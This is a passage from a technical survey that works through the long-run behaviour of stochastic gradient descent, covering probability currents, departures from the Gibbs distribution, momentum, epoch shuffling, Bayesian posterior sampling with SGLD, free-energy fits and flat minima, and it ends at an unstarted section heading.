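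The current is J = (DS⁻¹ − H)θp, so it vanishes only if D = HS. Since D is symmetric, HS must equal SH, so H commutes with both S and D. Conversely, if H and D commute, S = H⁻¹D solves the equation for S and the current is zero. Symmetric matrices that commute share a set of perpendicular eigenvectors, so the noise components along these directions of curvature are uncorrelated.

| Diffusion matrix | Long-run covariance | Current | Gibbs distribution of L? |
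|---|---|---|---|
| D = TI | TH⁻¹ | zero | yes |
| D = cH | cI | zero | no |
| D = cH² | cH | zero | no |
| H and D do not commute | solution of HS + SH = 2D | not zero | no |

The second row is the closest to real networks, where the noise covariance is roughly aligned with the Hessian. If C = cH, the variance of θ is ηc/(2B) in every direction. Under a Gibbs distribution, the variance would be T/λ along a direction with curvature λ, so θ would spread ten times as far along a direction with a hundredth of the curvature. For squared loss with small errors, the earlier approximation C ≈ 2L·H gives a variance of about ηL/B, where L is the loss at the minimum. Wu and colleagues similarly conclude that the distribution near a minimum is roughly equally wide in every direction, even when the curvature differs between directions.

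The average risk cannot reveal the difference. Taking the trace of both sides of the equation for S gives tr(HS) = tr(D), so the average risk exceeds its minimum by

½ tr(HS) = ½ tr(D) = η tr(C)/(4B)

This depends only on the total noise, not on how the noise is distributed among the directions. Testing whether the long-run distribution is a Gibbs distribution therefore requires measuring the parameters themselves.

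### Circulating probability

For an example with a current, let H = diag(1, 4), and suppose that the gradient noise has variance 1 along both directions and a correlation of 0.5:

2D = (η/B) [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]

Dividing each entry by the sum of the two curvatures involved gives

S = (η/B) [[0.5, 0.1], [0.1, 0.125]]

A Gibbs distribution with T = η/(2B) would have the same two variances but no correlation. The contours of the actual distribution are ellipses tilted by 14°. The probability flows with velocity

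v = (DS⁻¹ − H)θ = [[−2/7, 10/7], [−5/14, 2/7]] θ

The eigenvalues of this matrix are ±i√(3/7), so the flow goes round the ellipses at about 0.65 radians per unit of time, in this case clockwise. One turn takes 9.6 units, or 960 steps at η = 0.01. The batch size doesn't affect the rate, because it cancels in DS⁻¹.

A single run does not visibly circulate. Even along the flatter direction, a displacement mostly fades within one or two units of time, and the flow turns by less than 40° in one unit. The circulation is a slight bias in a jittery motion, and it can be detected only by averaging over a long run.

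Adhikari, Kabakçıoğlu and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning in and out of equilibrium*, measure this bias by the area that θ sweeps out around the minimum. In the plane of two eigenvectors of H, the average area per unit of time is

Aᵢⱼ = Dᵢⱼ(λᵢ − λⱼ)/(λᵢ + λⱼ)

with counterclockwise areas positive. Circulation thus requires both correlated noise and unequal curvatures. In the example, A₁₂ is −0.15η/B.

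They also calculate the entropy production, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of a path of θ and the same path reversed. It measures how well one could tell a recording of θ from the same recording played backwards. Its average is zero if there is no current, and 0.6 per unit of time in the example.

Adhikari and colleagues tested the theory on a regression network with 7 parameters and a linear digit classifier with 490, using simulations of 10 to 100 million steps. The measured covariances and areas agreed closely with the predictions. The integral fluctuation theorem, a general law of non-equilibrium physics, requires exp(−σ) to average exactly 1, where σ is the entropy production along a path. The measured average was within 0.02% of 1 for the regression network and within 2% for the classifier.

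Currents between individual pairs of directions may be much weaker in larger networks. Lowering the correlation in the two-parameter example from 0.5 to 0.066, the average that Zhang and colleagues measured, reduces the rotation rate from 0.65 to 0.08 and the entropy production from 0.6 to 0.008. But a large network has very many pairs of directions, so its total entropy production could still be large.

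### The claim that SGD moves in closed loops

Pratik Chaudhari and Stefano Soatto, in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, draw a bolder conclusion from unequal noise. They define a potential from the long-run density,

Φ = −(η/(2B)) ln p

and show that it generally differs from L. The most likely parameters are then the minima of Φ. When the noise varies with position, these can lie away from the minima of L, as in the one-parameter example. They also argue that the most likely paths of SGD are closed loops.

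They split the drift into a part that pushes θ down the potential Φ and a remainder j, which moves θ around without changing the density. They assume that a unique steady state exists and that j has zero divergence. The second assumption holds automatically in a quadratic valley with constant noise, but elsewhere the theory covers only the combinations of L and C that satisfy it.

j can vanish even when the noise is not isotropic. If D = cH, for example, the noise is unequal across directions, but H and D commute, so j is zero. Chaudhari and Soatto are therefore wrong to state that j is nonzero whenever the noise is not isotropic. In more than two dimensions, a flow with zero divergence also need not follow closed loops. For example, a flow that turns at rate 1 in one plane and at rate √2 in another never returns exactly to its starting point.

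They illustrate the theory with a two-dimensional potential that has two wells. When they add a strong rotating force, the motion settles into a loop around the saddle between the wells. But this force is not the gradient of any function, whereas SGD always drifts down the gradient of a risk. The noise in the example is also uniform and isotropic, and with such noise SGD's long-run current would be zero. The example therefore does not correspond to SGD on any loss.

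Chaudhari and Soatto's evidence from real training comes from a small network that they trained for 100,000 epochs on reduced images of digits. They recorded the weights after each epoch and discarded the first 1,000 epochs. The changes in the weights contained slow components, and the weights remained correlated over very long delays. Chaudhari and Soatto interpret both as signs of periodic motion.

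Flat directions are a simpler explanation for the long correlations. In a quadratic valley with constant noise, the covariance between θ at one time and θ at a time s later is

exp(−Hs)S

This contains only decaying exponentials and does not oscillate, even if probability circulates. The decay takes about 1/(ηλ) steps, or 100 million steps at their learning rate of 0.001 and a curvature of 0.00001. Slow components could also come from training that had not yet settled, since the size of the full gradient was still falling and dropped by a factor of about 3 over the run.

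Detecting circulation requires comparing two parameters, so the frequency spectrum of a single weight cannot reveal it. In the example above, the covariance of θ₁ with the value of θ₂ half a unit of time earlier is 0.061η/B, while the covariance of θ₂ with the value of θ₁ half a unit of time earlier is 0.014η/B. The two would be equal if the current were zero.

### Momentum, oscillations and slow diffusion

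SGD with momentum does have a genuine tendency to oscillate. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021), in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, describe it by the Langevin equation with inertia. With momentum coefficient m and no weight decay, it becomes

½η(1 + m) d²θ/dt² + (1 − m) dθ/dt = −∇L + √(ηC/B) ξ(t)

where ξ(t) is the formal derivative of Brownian motion. The first coefficient acts as the mass and the second as the friction. Plain SGD (m = 0) still has a small mass of η/2, which comes from its finite steps.

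In a valley of curvature λ, this particle oscillates if ηλ exceeds (1 − m)²/(2(1 + m)). For η = 0.0001 and m = 0.9, the threshold is a curvature of 26.3. The discrete algorithm oscillates if ηλ exceeds (1 − √m)², which also gives 26.3. The equation is less accurate for plain SGD (m = 0), where it gives a threshold of ηλ = 0.5 and the algorithm's actual threshold is 1.

The oscillation produces a current in the phase space of position and velocity. This current does not imply that SGD is out of equilibrium in the physical sense, although Kunin and colleagues describe it as broken detailed balance. A pendulum in air at constant temperature has the same kind of current, because a positive velocity always increases its position. Physicists reverse the velocity when they play a path backwards, and by that standard the pendulum satisfies detailed balance. The circulation in the two-parameter example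 differs because it takes place among the positions themselves.

Kunin and colleagues also disagree with Chaudhari and Soatto about the shape of the flow. In a quadratic valley, motion along each eigenvector of H oscillates at its own frequency. Unless the ratios of these frequencies are all rational, the combined path never closes and gradually fills a surface. Kunin and colleagues consider this far more likely than a limit cycle in real networks, which have many different curvatures.

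They assume that C = cH and find that the particle's position has a variance of ηc/(2B(1 − m)) in every direction. This is the earlier result with the learning rate replaced by the effective learning rate. They tested it by continuing to train a ResNet-18 image classifier and observing its path along the sharpest and the 30th-sharpest directions. The curvatures differed by a factor of about 6, so a Gibbs distribution would be about 2.4 times as wide along the flatter direction. The path spread about equally far along both.

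A second test concerned the average squared length of a step, for which the theory predicts

η² tr(C)/(B(1 − m²))

After estimating tr(C) from one run, Kunin and colleagues correctly predicted the step length at other learning rates, batch sizes and momentum coefficients. These predictions support their claim that the network stays in the same quadratic valley less strongly than they think, because the formula does not require a quadratic risk. It follows from adding up independent noise in the running sum of gradients, provided the noise dominates and C stays the same.

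They found that the weights of five trained image classifiers kept moving away from their starting values during ten more epochs of training. The squared distance from the weights at the start of those epochs grew as a power of the number of steps. For Brownian motion, the exponent is 1. The measured exponent depended on the learning rate, batch size and momentum, and a higher learning rate made it smaller. Physicists call such motion anomalous diffusion.

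In a quadratic valley, the distance stops growing once θ has spread over its long-run distribution. It levels off first in the sharp directions and much later in the flat ones, so the combined distance can look like a power law with an exponent below 1 for a long time. Ten epochs on ImageNet with a batch size of 256 are about 50,000 steps. At η = 0.0001 and m = 0.9, this is 50 units of time at the effective learning rate, so directions with curvatures below about 0.02 had not settled. In the experiments, the sharp directions had therefore reached a steady state, while the flat ones were either still approaching one or wandering endlessly.

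### Larger fluctuations in steeper directions

Yu Feng and Yuhai Tu reported a more striking departure from the Gibbs distribution. In their measurements, the weights varied less along flat directions than along steep ones, a pattern they called the inverse variance–flatness relation. Adhikari and colleagues found the same pattern in their regression network.

Adhikari and colleagues explain it by overshooting: a large slope on one side of a narrow valley throws θ onto the opposite side. To show that the relation does not require a current, they construct an "earthquake model", in which a random displacement shifts the whole landscape at each step:

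θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L(θₖ + ζzₖ)

Here zₖ is a vector of independent Gaussian numbers and ζ sets the size of the displacement. Near a minimum, the noise is −ηζHzₖ, so D = ηζ²H²/2 and the long-run variance along each direction is ηζ²λ/2. This is the case in the third row of the table above, where the current is zero and the long-run variance grows with the curvature. It grows because the noise variance increases faster than the curvature. This holds even when ηλ is tiny, so overshooting is not necessary.

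Real gradient noise can have this property to some degree. The highest exponent that Zhang and colleagues measured, about 1.4, would make the variance of θ grow as λ^0.4. At large learning rates, overshooting from finite steps also increases the variance, doubling it at ηλ = 1.

Training in shuffled epochs can produce a much stronger effect, because the noise terms within an epoch largely cancel in flat directions but not in sharp ones.

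To quantify this, let P again be the length of an epoch in units of t. With independent draws, the noise accumulated in an epoch has covariance 2DP. Adhikari and colleagues calculate that shuffling changes this to approximately

(P²/12) H(2DP)H

when P is small compared with 1/λ. The variance at the end of each epoch is then λDP²/12 along a direction with curvature λ, instead of D/λ. The ratio of the two is (λP)²/12.

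θ varies more within an epoch than at its ends. Its random displacement during the epoch is approximately a Brownian bridge, with an average variance of DP/3. With 500 steps per epoch and η = 0.01, P = 500 × 0.01 = 5. For λ = 0.01, independent draws give a variance of 100D, while shuffling gives 1.7D averaged over all steps and 0.02D at the ends of epochs.

If D is proportional to λ, independent draws give the same variance in every direction. With shuffling, the variance averaged over an epoch is proportional to λ in flat directions and levels off in sharp ones. Shuffling therefore reproduces the inverse relation without any unusual dependence of the noise on curvature. The NanoGPT measurement described earlier used independent draws, and the variances were nearly equal, as this explanation predicts. However, the curvatures covered only a narrow range.

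Noise correlations within epochs may not be the whole explanation. Corlouer and colleagues cite work by Gross and others that attributes a similar relation in two-layer linear networks to unequal noise. One could test this directly by training the same network with and without shuffling and measuring the variance over a wide range of curvatures.

Adhikari and colleagues compared the two sampling schemes, mainly to check their predictions for each. In both the regression network and the digit classifier, the variances at the ends of epochs were almost 10,000 times smaller with shuffling. A factor of 10,000 corresponds to λP of about 0.035, so the epochs were short relative to the curvature. Both schemes produced circulating currents.

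Shuffling also moved the centre of the distribution away from the minimum of L. For large datasets and many steps per epoch, their formula implies an additional term in the potential of

(η/(4B)) × (average squared length of the single-example gradients)

This term favours places where the individual gradients are small. It changes the mean position, whereas the varying noise in the one-parameter example moved only the peak. The shift is proportional to the learning rate and was small in these experiments. Despite the shift, shuffled SGD ended closer to the minimum on average because its fluctuations were smaller.

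### Whether a steady state exists

So far we have assumed that the distribution of θ eventually settles. It never does along a flat direction with noise, because the variance keeps growing. Along a direction with neither slope nor noise, θ stays at its initial value, so any distribution of initial values is a steady state.

Networks with more parameters than examples have both problems to some extent. At any given θ, the noise is zero in most directions. Every θ that fits all examples exactly is also a steady state by itself, because both the gradient and the noise vanish there.

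Barbieri, Bonforte and Ibarrondo (2025), in *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?*, prove that the Langevin equation has at least one steady state even when D is degenerate, meaning that some directions have no noise. Their main condition is that, far from the origin, the slope of the risk pulls θ inwards at least in proportion to its distance from the origin. The noise must also stay bounded and vary smoothly enough, and the risk must not be too far from convex.

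Barbieri and colleagues first add a little isotropic noise to SGD. The resulting equation has a unique steady state, and the distribution approaches it exponentially fast. They then let the extra noise go to zero. The inward pull prevents probability from escaping to infinity, so a subsequence of these steady states converges to a steady state of the original equation. The limit need not be unique, and the proof does not establish that SGD approaches it. According to them, nobody has proved convergence when the noise is degenerate and the risk is non-quadratic.

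Some training problems do not meet these conditions. In linear regression, gradient noise usually grows in proportion to the distance from the minimum, so it is unbounded, although a steady state can still exist, as in the example with power-law tails. The condition on the slope matters more. If a classifier can fit all its labels, scaling up its weights lowers the cross-entropy loss indefinitely, so without weight decay there is no minimum at finite weights for SGD to settle around.

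Weight decay with coefficient ρ adds a curvature of ρ in every direction, which keeps the parameters from diffusing without bound along flat directions. The distribution then settles over about 1/(ηρ) steps. With ρ = 0.0005, this is 20,000 steps at η = 0.1 and 2 million at η = 0.001.

Even when a steady state exists, it may not have a density. Barbieri and colleagues give an example in which two parameters have equal curvature but only one has noise. In the long run, the noisy parameter has a Gaussian distribution and the other is exactly zero, so all the probability lies on a line.

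Missing noise does not always confine the distribution in this way, because the slope can spread the noise to other directions. Let H = diag(1, 4) again, with noise only along the diagonal, so that 2D = (η/B) [[1, 1], [1, 1]]. Then

S = (η/B) [[0.5, 0.2], [0.2, 0.125]]

This matrix has a positive determinant, so the distribution spreads over the whole plane. Each noise kick moves both parameters equally, but the second then returns to zero faster, which moves θ off the diagonal. In a quadratic valley with constant noise, the distribution spreads over the whole parameter space whenever no eigenvector of H lies entirely in the noiseless directions. Here H and D do not commute, so the steady state also has a probability current.

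When the risk has several minima, Barbieri and colleagues suggest approximating the steady state by a weighted sum of local distributions, one around each minimum. The equation for S describes the shape of each local distribution when the local noise is nearly constant. The weights are harder to find because they depend on the noise along the paths between minima, and Barbieri and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

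## Whether SGD samples from a Bayesian posterior or minimises a free energy

In Bayesian statistics, the posterior is the probability distribution of θ given the data. It has the form of a Gibbs distribution, and statisticians often need random samples from it. If the long-run distribution of SGD matched the posterior, snapshots of θ from an ordinary training run could serve as those samples. An exact match requires uniform, isotropic noise, which SGD lacks when it trains neural networks, but its long-run distribution might still be close to the posterior or share some properties of a Gibbs distribution.

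### The posterior as a Gibbs distribution

Bayes' rule starts from a prior density π(θ), which expresses what one believes before seeing the data, and multiplies it by the probability that the model assigns to the data. If L is the average negative log-likelihood of N independent examples, that probability is exp(−NL), so

posterior ∝ π(θ) exp(−NL(θ))

With a flat prior, the posterior is a Gibbs distribution with temperature 1/N. Any other prior π(θ) adds a term −(1/N) ln π(θ) to the risk. For example, a Gaussian prior with variance v amounts to weight decay with coefficient 1/(Nv).

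SGD with uniform, isotropic noise has temperature T = ησ²/(2B), so it samples from the posterior if η = 2B/(Nσ²). The posterior narrows as the dataset grows, but the noise in SGD hardly depends on N, so doubling the dataset halves the required learning rate.

In the coin model from the discussion of the Hessian, the gradient variance and the curvature at the minimum are both 0.21. After 1,000 tosses, the posterior variance of θ is about 1/(1,000 × 0.21) = 0.0048. With B = 10, the formula gives 0.095 as the learning rate at which SGD with independent draws has the same variance. If the program reshuffles the tosses every epoch, much of the noise cancels, and the variance at the ends of epochs is about a quarter as large.

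### The best learning rate in a quadratic valley

With more parameters, a single learning rate usually cannot reproduce the shape of the posterior, so Mandt and colleagues look for the one that comes closest. They measure the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(q/f) under q, where q is the long-run density of SGD and f is the posterior. The divergence is zero only if q and f are equal.

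Near a quadratic minimum, the posterior is a Gaussian with covariance H⁻¹/N. If the noise is constant, SGD has a Gaussian distribution whose covariance S satisfies HS + SH = ηC/B. For two Gaussians with the same mean, the divergence is

½[N tr(HS) − ln det S] + constant

The equation for S gives tr(HS) = η tr(C)/(2B). Since S is proportional to η/B, ln det S equals d ln(η/B) plus a constant, where d is the number of parameters. Setting the derivative with respect to η/B to zero gives the best learning rate:

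η = 2(B/N) · d/tr(C)

The eigenvalues of D average 1/N at this learning rate, which is 0.004 for N = 50,000, B = 100 and an average noise variance of 1 per parameter.

At this learning rate, the risk exceeds its minimum by d/(2N) on average, as it does under the posterior, even if the two distributions have very different shapes. Suppose there are two parameters with curvatures 1 and 100, and C is proportional to H. The posterior variances are 1/N and 0.01/N, but SGD has a variance of about 0.02/N in both directions, which is 50 times too small in the flat direction and twice too large in the sharp one.

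An exact match requires S = H⁻¹/N. Substituting this into the equation for S gives D = I/N, so the noise must be isotropic. This requirement is in addition to the assumptions of Gaussian kicks, constant C, small steps and a quadratic risk.

Mandt and colleagues show that the noise need not be isotropic if the learning rate is replaced with a matrix, K = (2B/N)C⁻¹. Each kick then has covariance KCK/B = 2K/N, so the same matrix scales the force and sets the variance of the kicks. This is the fluctuation–dissipation relation that friction provides in a fluid. For a large network, however, K would have trillions of entries, and C has no inverse if there are more parameters than examples. They suggest adding a little isotropic noise to make C invertible, or giving each parameter its own learning rate, 2B/(NCᵢᵢ), which is exact only if C is diagonal.

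In their tests on linear regression with wine-quality data, the measured covariances of SGD closely matched the predicted ones. This model has one minimum and few parameters, so it satisfies the assumptions far better than a deep network does.

### Adding noise of the right kind

Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, took a different approach. Rather than adjusting the minibatch noise, they add isotropic Gaussian noise that outweighs it:

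θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − ηĝₖ + √(2η/N) ξₖ

The added term is the Euler–Maruyama kick for a temperature of 1/N. Its size is proportional to √η, while the minibatch kick is proportional to η, so the minibatch noise becomes negligible as the learning rate shrinks. For N = 50,000, B = 100 and a gradient variance of 1 in every direction, the variances per step are:

| Learning rate | Minibatch noise, η²σ²/B | Added noise, 2η/N | Total temperature × N |
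|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 11 |
| 0.004 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 |
| 0.0004 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 |
| 0.00004 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.01 |

The two are equal at a learning rate of 0.004, where SGD alone has the same temperature as the posterior. Welling and Teh's algorithm, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), behaves like ordinary SGD well above this rate and samples approximately from the posterior well below it.

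"Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics" (Welling and Teh, 2011) gradually reduces the learning rate, so a run passes from optimisation to sampling without changing the update rule. In a test with two parameters, 100 data points and a posterior with two peaks, samples from 10,000 passes through the data reproduced the posterior accurately.

If the gradient noise differs between directions, the added noise must dominate it in every direction. In the notation used here, Welling and Teh's condition is that ηNc/(2B) is much smaller than 1, where c is the largest eigenvalue of C. If c is 1,000 times the average variance in the example above, the learning rate must be well below 0.000004. With such small steps, the sampler explores the posterior slowly, particularly in flat directions, where the posterior is widest. Even at a learning rate of 0.0004, a displacement along a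 direction with curvature 0.001 takes about 2.5 million steps, or 5,000 epochs, to fade. Welling and Teh acknowledge the slowdown and suggest keeping the learning rate constant once the discretisation error is negligible.

### The volume argument

A common explanation of why networks generalise relies on SGD being close to a posterior sampler without any added noise. The probability of a region under a Gibbs distribution depends on its volume as well as its loss. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), posterior sampling therefore selects a local minimum with a probability proportional to its "evidence". For a quadratic minimum with loss L₀ and a flat prior, the evidence is proportional to

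exp(−NL₀)/√(det H)

Singular learning theory extends this to models in which many parameter values give the same predictions, so that H has zero eigenvalues and the formula fails. Let V(a) be the volume of the region around a minimum where the loss is within a of its lowest value, and suppose that V(a) is proportional to a^μ for small a. Integrating exp(−NL) over the region gives a probability proportional to

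exp(−NL₀) N^(−μ)

For an ordinary quadratic minimum, μ is d/2. Degenerate minima, which have flat directions, have a smaller μ, and their advantage in probability grows with the amount of data. At N = 50,000, lowering a region's μ by 10 raises its probability as much as lowering its minimum loss by about 0.002.

Some people who discuss singular learning theory conclude that SGD favours regions with a large volume of low loss, because its long-run distribution is approximately exp(−L/T). The main objection is that this distribution requires uniform, isotropic noise, a condition that *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* also states.

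At low temperatures, even moderate variations in the noise can outweigh large differences in volume, which weakens the possible reply that these variations may be too small to matter. Suppose two one-dimensional valleys have the same shape and a barrier of 0.001 between them, and D is 1/N in one and 2/N in the other, with N = 50,000. The formula from the previous section gives a density at the quieter minimum about 140 billion times that at the noisier one. A difference of ½ in μ, which corresponds to one additional flat direction, changes the probability only by a factor of √N, or about 224.

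SGD would also need time to move between the valleys. At a temperature of 1/N, the waiting time to cross this barrier contains a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. If a network can fit every example exactly, the noise is zero at every exact fit, so SGD can stop at the first one it reaches, whatever the volume around it. The volume argument is therefore unconvincing as a claim about the long-run distribution of networks. A more modest version, that larger regions are easier to reach from a random starting point, does not require a Gibbs distribution.

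### Comparing the functions that SGD and Bayesian sampling find

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this version. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even digits from odd ones, using 10,000 MNIST images and squared loss. They repeated this a million times from new random parameters, stopping each run after the first epoch without training errors. After each run they recorded how the network labelled 100 test images, and they then counted how often each pattern of labels occurred, out of about 10³⁰ possible patterns.

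One could estimate the Bayesian probability of a pattern by drawing parameters at random from the initial distribution, keeping only those that fit the training data, and counting how often they produce the pattern. This would take far too long, so Mingard and colleagues approximated the network by a Gaussian process, which is its limit as the layers become infinitely wide, and drew a million patterns from the posterior of that process.

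The two samples had 913 patterns in common. These made up 97.70% of the SGD sample and 99.96% of the Bayesian one, and the two estimates of a pattern's probability typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

The agreement across 913 patterns is impressive, but it is weaker evidence than 913 independent results would be. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so one can approximate a pattern's probability from the error rates on individual images. If both methods tend to misclassify the same images, their probabilities for most of the patterns will agree.

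The experiment also does not test the Langevin equation. The runs stop early, so the results depend on the initial parameters and the path to the first fit rather than on a long-run distribution. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for Adam, Adagrad and other optimisers, which rescale the gradients and their noise differently. They conclude that the main bias towards simple, accurate functions exists before training and comes from how parameters map to functions, and that the optimiser has a smaller effect.

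Other comparisons show weaker agreement. Mingard and colleagues also sampled from the neural tangent kernel, which approximates gradient descent for infinitely wide layers and infinitesimal steps. They found that the patterns in ten million of these samples accounted for only 65.8% of the SGD sample, and they suspect that the infinitesimal learning rate is responsible. They also cite Wenzel and others, who sampled finite-width networks directly and found larger differences between SGD and Bayesian networks.

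### Free energy and how to measure it

Physicists describe the Gibbs distribution in another way, as the distribution that minimises the free energy

F = U − TS

Here U is the average risk, and S is the entropy, the average of −ln p, which is larger for more spread-out distributions. (In this part S is not the covariance matrix.) The free energy of any density p exceeds that of the Gibbs distribution by T times the KL divergence from p to the Gibbs distribution, so only the Gibbs distribution minimises it. When Mandt and colleagues choose the learning rate that gives the smallest divergence from the posterior, they are minimising the free energy at T = 1/N among the distributions that SGD can produce.

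In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) take the distribution that SGD produces at a given learning rate and look for a temperature at which its free energy is lower than that of the distributions at other learning rates. Earlier work, including Chaudhari and Soatto's, which used an altered potential, instead fixed the temperature in advance as a multiple of η/B.

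They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 for 1.6 million steps at 28 learning rates, with independently drawn batches of 128 images. The networks were scale-invariant, and they rescaled the weights to length 1 after every step to keep the effective step size fixed. A network with 8 channels was too small to fit all the training images, but one with 64 channels could reach 100% training accuracy.

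The loss is easy to measure, but a reliable estimate of the entropy would need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Sadrtdinov and colleagues instead take 1,000 weight vectors from a run, connect each to its 50 nearest neighbours and add up the lengths of the connections. The entropy estimate is d times the logarithm of this total, plus a constant. Doubling all distances thus adds d ln 2, as it should, but the estimate may still have a large bias. The temperature is the slope

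T = dU/dS

from one learning rate to the next. The constant in the entropy has no effect on it.

This choice makes the derivative of F zero at the observed learning rate, and Sadrtdinov and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum condition holds "by construction". They can still test whether T exists over a wide range of learning rates and rises with η. If U and S both increase with η, the slope of U against S is automatically positive. The observed state is then a minimum of F rather than a maximum if that slope also increases with η, so the free-energy hypothesis depends on whether the loss rises faster and faster relative to the entropy.

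For the small network, it did so at learning rates between 0.00018 and 0.01. The large network behaved similarly between 0.001 and 0.0052. Tests with ResNet-18 and CIFAR-100 gave the same pattern.

At lower learning rates, the loss and entropy of the large network kept falling throughout training. Sadrtdinov and colleagues calculated the temperature dU/dS along the training run, found that it decayed towards zero, and compared this to a phase transition. But any cloud of points that shrinks towards a minimum with zero loss shows the same decay, even without noise. If the typical distance from the minimum is r in d dimensions, the loss U is proportional to r² and the entropy S is d ln r plus a constant, so dU/dS = 2U/d, which falls to zero with the loss.

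Their explanation of why the networks differ is more informative. They draw the familiar contrast between conflicting targets and a shared solution, and illustrate it on a sphere, where each example's loss is the squared distance from the plane of a great circle. Two great circles always intersect, and SGD with two examples converged to an intersection. It kept fluctuating with three examples, whose circles usually have no common point.

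The large network lay between these cases. If all examples share an exact, quadratic minimum, the single-example gradients should shrink in proportion to the full gradient. In the experiment, their average size shrank more slowly, as the size of the full gradient to the power of about 0.78. The exponent approached 1 when the researchers trained on fewer images.

### The ideal-gas comparison

In a second study, the temperature comes from a formula instead of a fit. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics…*, let the length r of the weights change, with weight decay ρ pulling it towards zero. They assume that the noise is isotropic along the sphere, with a single-example variance of σ² per direction when r = 1. Gradients of a scale-invariant loss shrink as 1/r, so the direction of θ has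 a Gibbs distribution with temperature

T = ησ²/(2Br²)

The noise adds η²(d − 1)σ²/(Br²) to r² per step on average, and weight decay removes about 2ηρr². When the two balance,

ρ · r²/2 = (d − 1)/2 · T

This has the form of the ideal gas law, pV = RT, with weight decay as pressure and half the squared length of the weights as volume. The loss does not appear because the gradient is always perpendicular to θ. Li, Malladi and Arora used the same balance of weight lengths to test the Langevin equation. The law would hold for any long-run distribution of directions, whether or not it is a Gibbs distribution, as long as the total noise variance along the sphere is constant.

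For real networks, Sadrtdinov and colleagues drop the assumption of isotropic noise. The energy is then no longer the training loss but a potential Φ that nobody can write down for a deep network. Any density p is a Gibbs distribution for the potential −T ln p, so this step has content only if the same Φ applies at every learning rate. Because Φ is unknown, they could not test whether SGD minimises the corresponding free energy. They tested the length of the weights and a relation for the entropy, which is a version of what physicists call a Maxwell relation:

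∂S/∂(ln η) − ∂S/∂(ln ρ) = (d − 1)/2

In a narrow ResNet-18 with 43,692 parameters trained on CIFAR-10, the noise variance σ² changed with the product ηρ, so the gas law with a fixed σ² failed. With the measured σ², the law predicted the length of the weights well except at large η and ρ, where the full gradient also lengthens them. After the entropy estimates were smoothed, the two sides of the Maxwell relation agreed to within about 3%.

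In *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (October 2026), Itin explained why the entropy relation holds even though the gas law with fixed noise does not. If the learning rate is multiplied by a, the weight decay divided by a, and the initial weights multiplied by √a, the gradients shrink by a factor of √a. Every SGD step is then √a times as long, while the fraction ηρ that weight decay removes is unchanged. With the same minibatches, the new run is therefore exactly the old run scaled by √a. Its entropy on the sphere is larger by ((d − 1)/2) ln a, and differentiating with respect to ln a gives the Maxwell relation.

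This proof doesn't require a Gibbs distribution or small steps, and the relation holds even if probability circulates. The 3% agreement therefore confirms the scale symmetry and the consistency of the measurements, but it is not evidence of equilibrium. It is also only weak evidence for the entropy estimates, because an error that depends only on ηρ cancels out of the relation.

Itin also assigns each direction in a quadratic valley its own temperature, equal to the curvature in that direction times the long-run variance along it. Finite steps increase the variance most in sharp directions, so even isotropic noise gives unequal temperatures.

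Differences between layers can also drive a current. Each normalised layer has its own weight norm and therefore its own effective learning rate. Itin shows that if two such groups of weights interact through the Hessian and have independent noise, their motion is reversible only if their noise temperatures are equal. Physical bodies in contact likewise exchange heat unless they have the same temperature.

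To look for irreversibility in real networks, Itin measured how the curvature along a step changes between its start and end. Reversing the step flips the sign of this change, so its average is zero in a reversible process. The average was not zero in convolutional networks trained with momentum on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Training may not have settled during the limited stretches measured, so the asymmetry could partly reflect remaining progress rather than a steady current.

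### What a fitted temperature measures

In a quadratic valley with constant noise, one can calculate the temperature that the free-energy method would find. The average risk exceeds its minimum by η tr(C)/(4B), and the entropy is (d/2) ln η plus a constant. A small change in ln η therefore changes U by η tr(C)/(4B) and S by d/2 per unit, which gives

T = dU/dS = η tr(C)/(2Bd)

This is the average of the eigenvalues of D, whatever the shape of C. Setting it to 1/N again gives Mandt and colleagues' best learning rate. The average is positive and rises with η even when the distribution is not a Gibbs distribution. The earlier two-parameter example with circulating probability has a fitted temperature of η/(2B), the same as if its noise were isotropic.

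A fitted temperature thus summarises how the loss and the spread of the weights change together as one varies the learning rate. It can't show that θ has the density exp(−L/T), or that any particular direction has this temperature. Sadrtdinov and colleagues themselves note that isotropic noise does not occur in practical networks and use the Gibbs distribution only to motivate their choice of free energy. (The Gibbs formula they quote has a temperature of 2ησ²/B, four times the correct value, but their measurements do not depend on it.)

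A better test is to measure the temperature in several directions. Under a Gibbs distribution with small steps, the curvature λ times the variance of the weights must be the same in all of them. The ResNet-18 experiment by Kunin and colleagues provides measurements in two directions. The weights spread about equally far along both, but the curvatures differed by a factor of about 6, so the temperatures did too.

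## Whether the noise leads SGD to flat minima

In the 1990s, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that networks generalise better at flat minima, where the curvatures are small and slight changes in the weights hardly affect the loss. Many researchers have since credited the noise in SGD with finding such minima. The noise could do this in two ways. A rare, large fluctuation could carry θ over the barrier between two valleys, and this could happen more often from sharp valleys than from flat ones. Or ordinary fluctuations could push θ along a connected valley of equally good minima, towards the parts where the valley is wider. If SGD ends up at a flatter minimum than gradient descent, either mechanism could be responsible.

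### Crossing a barrier with uniform noise

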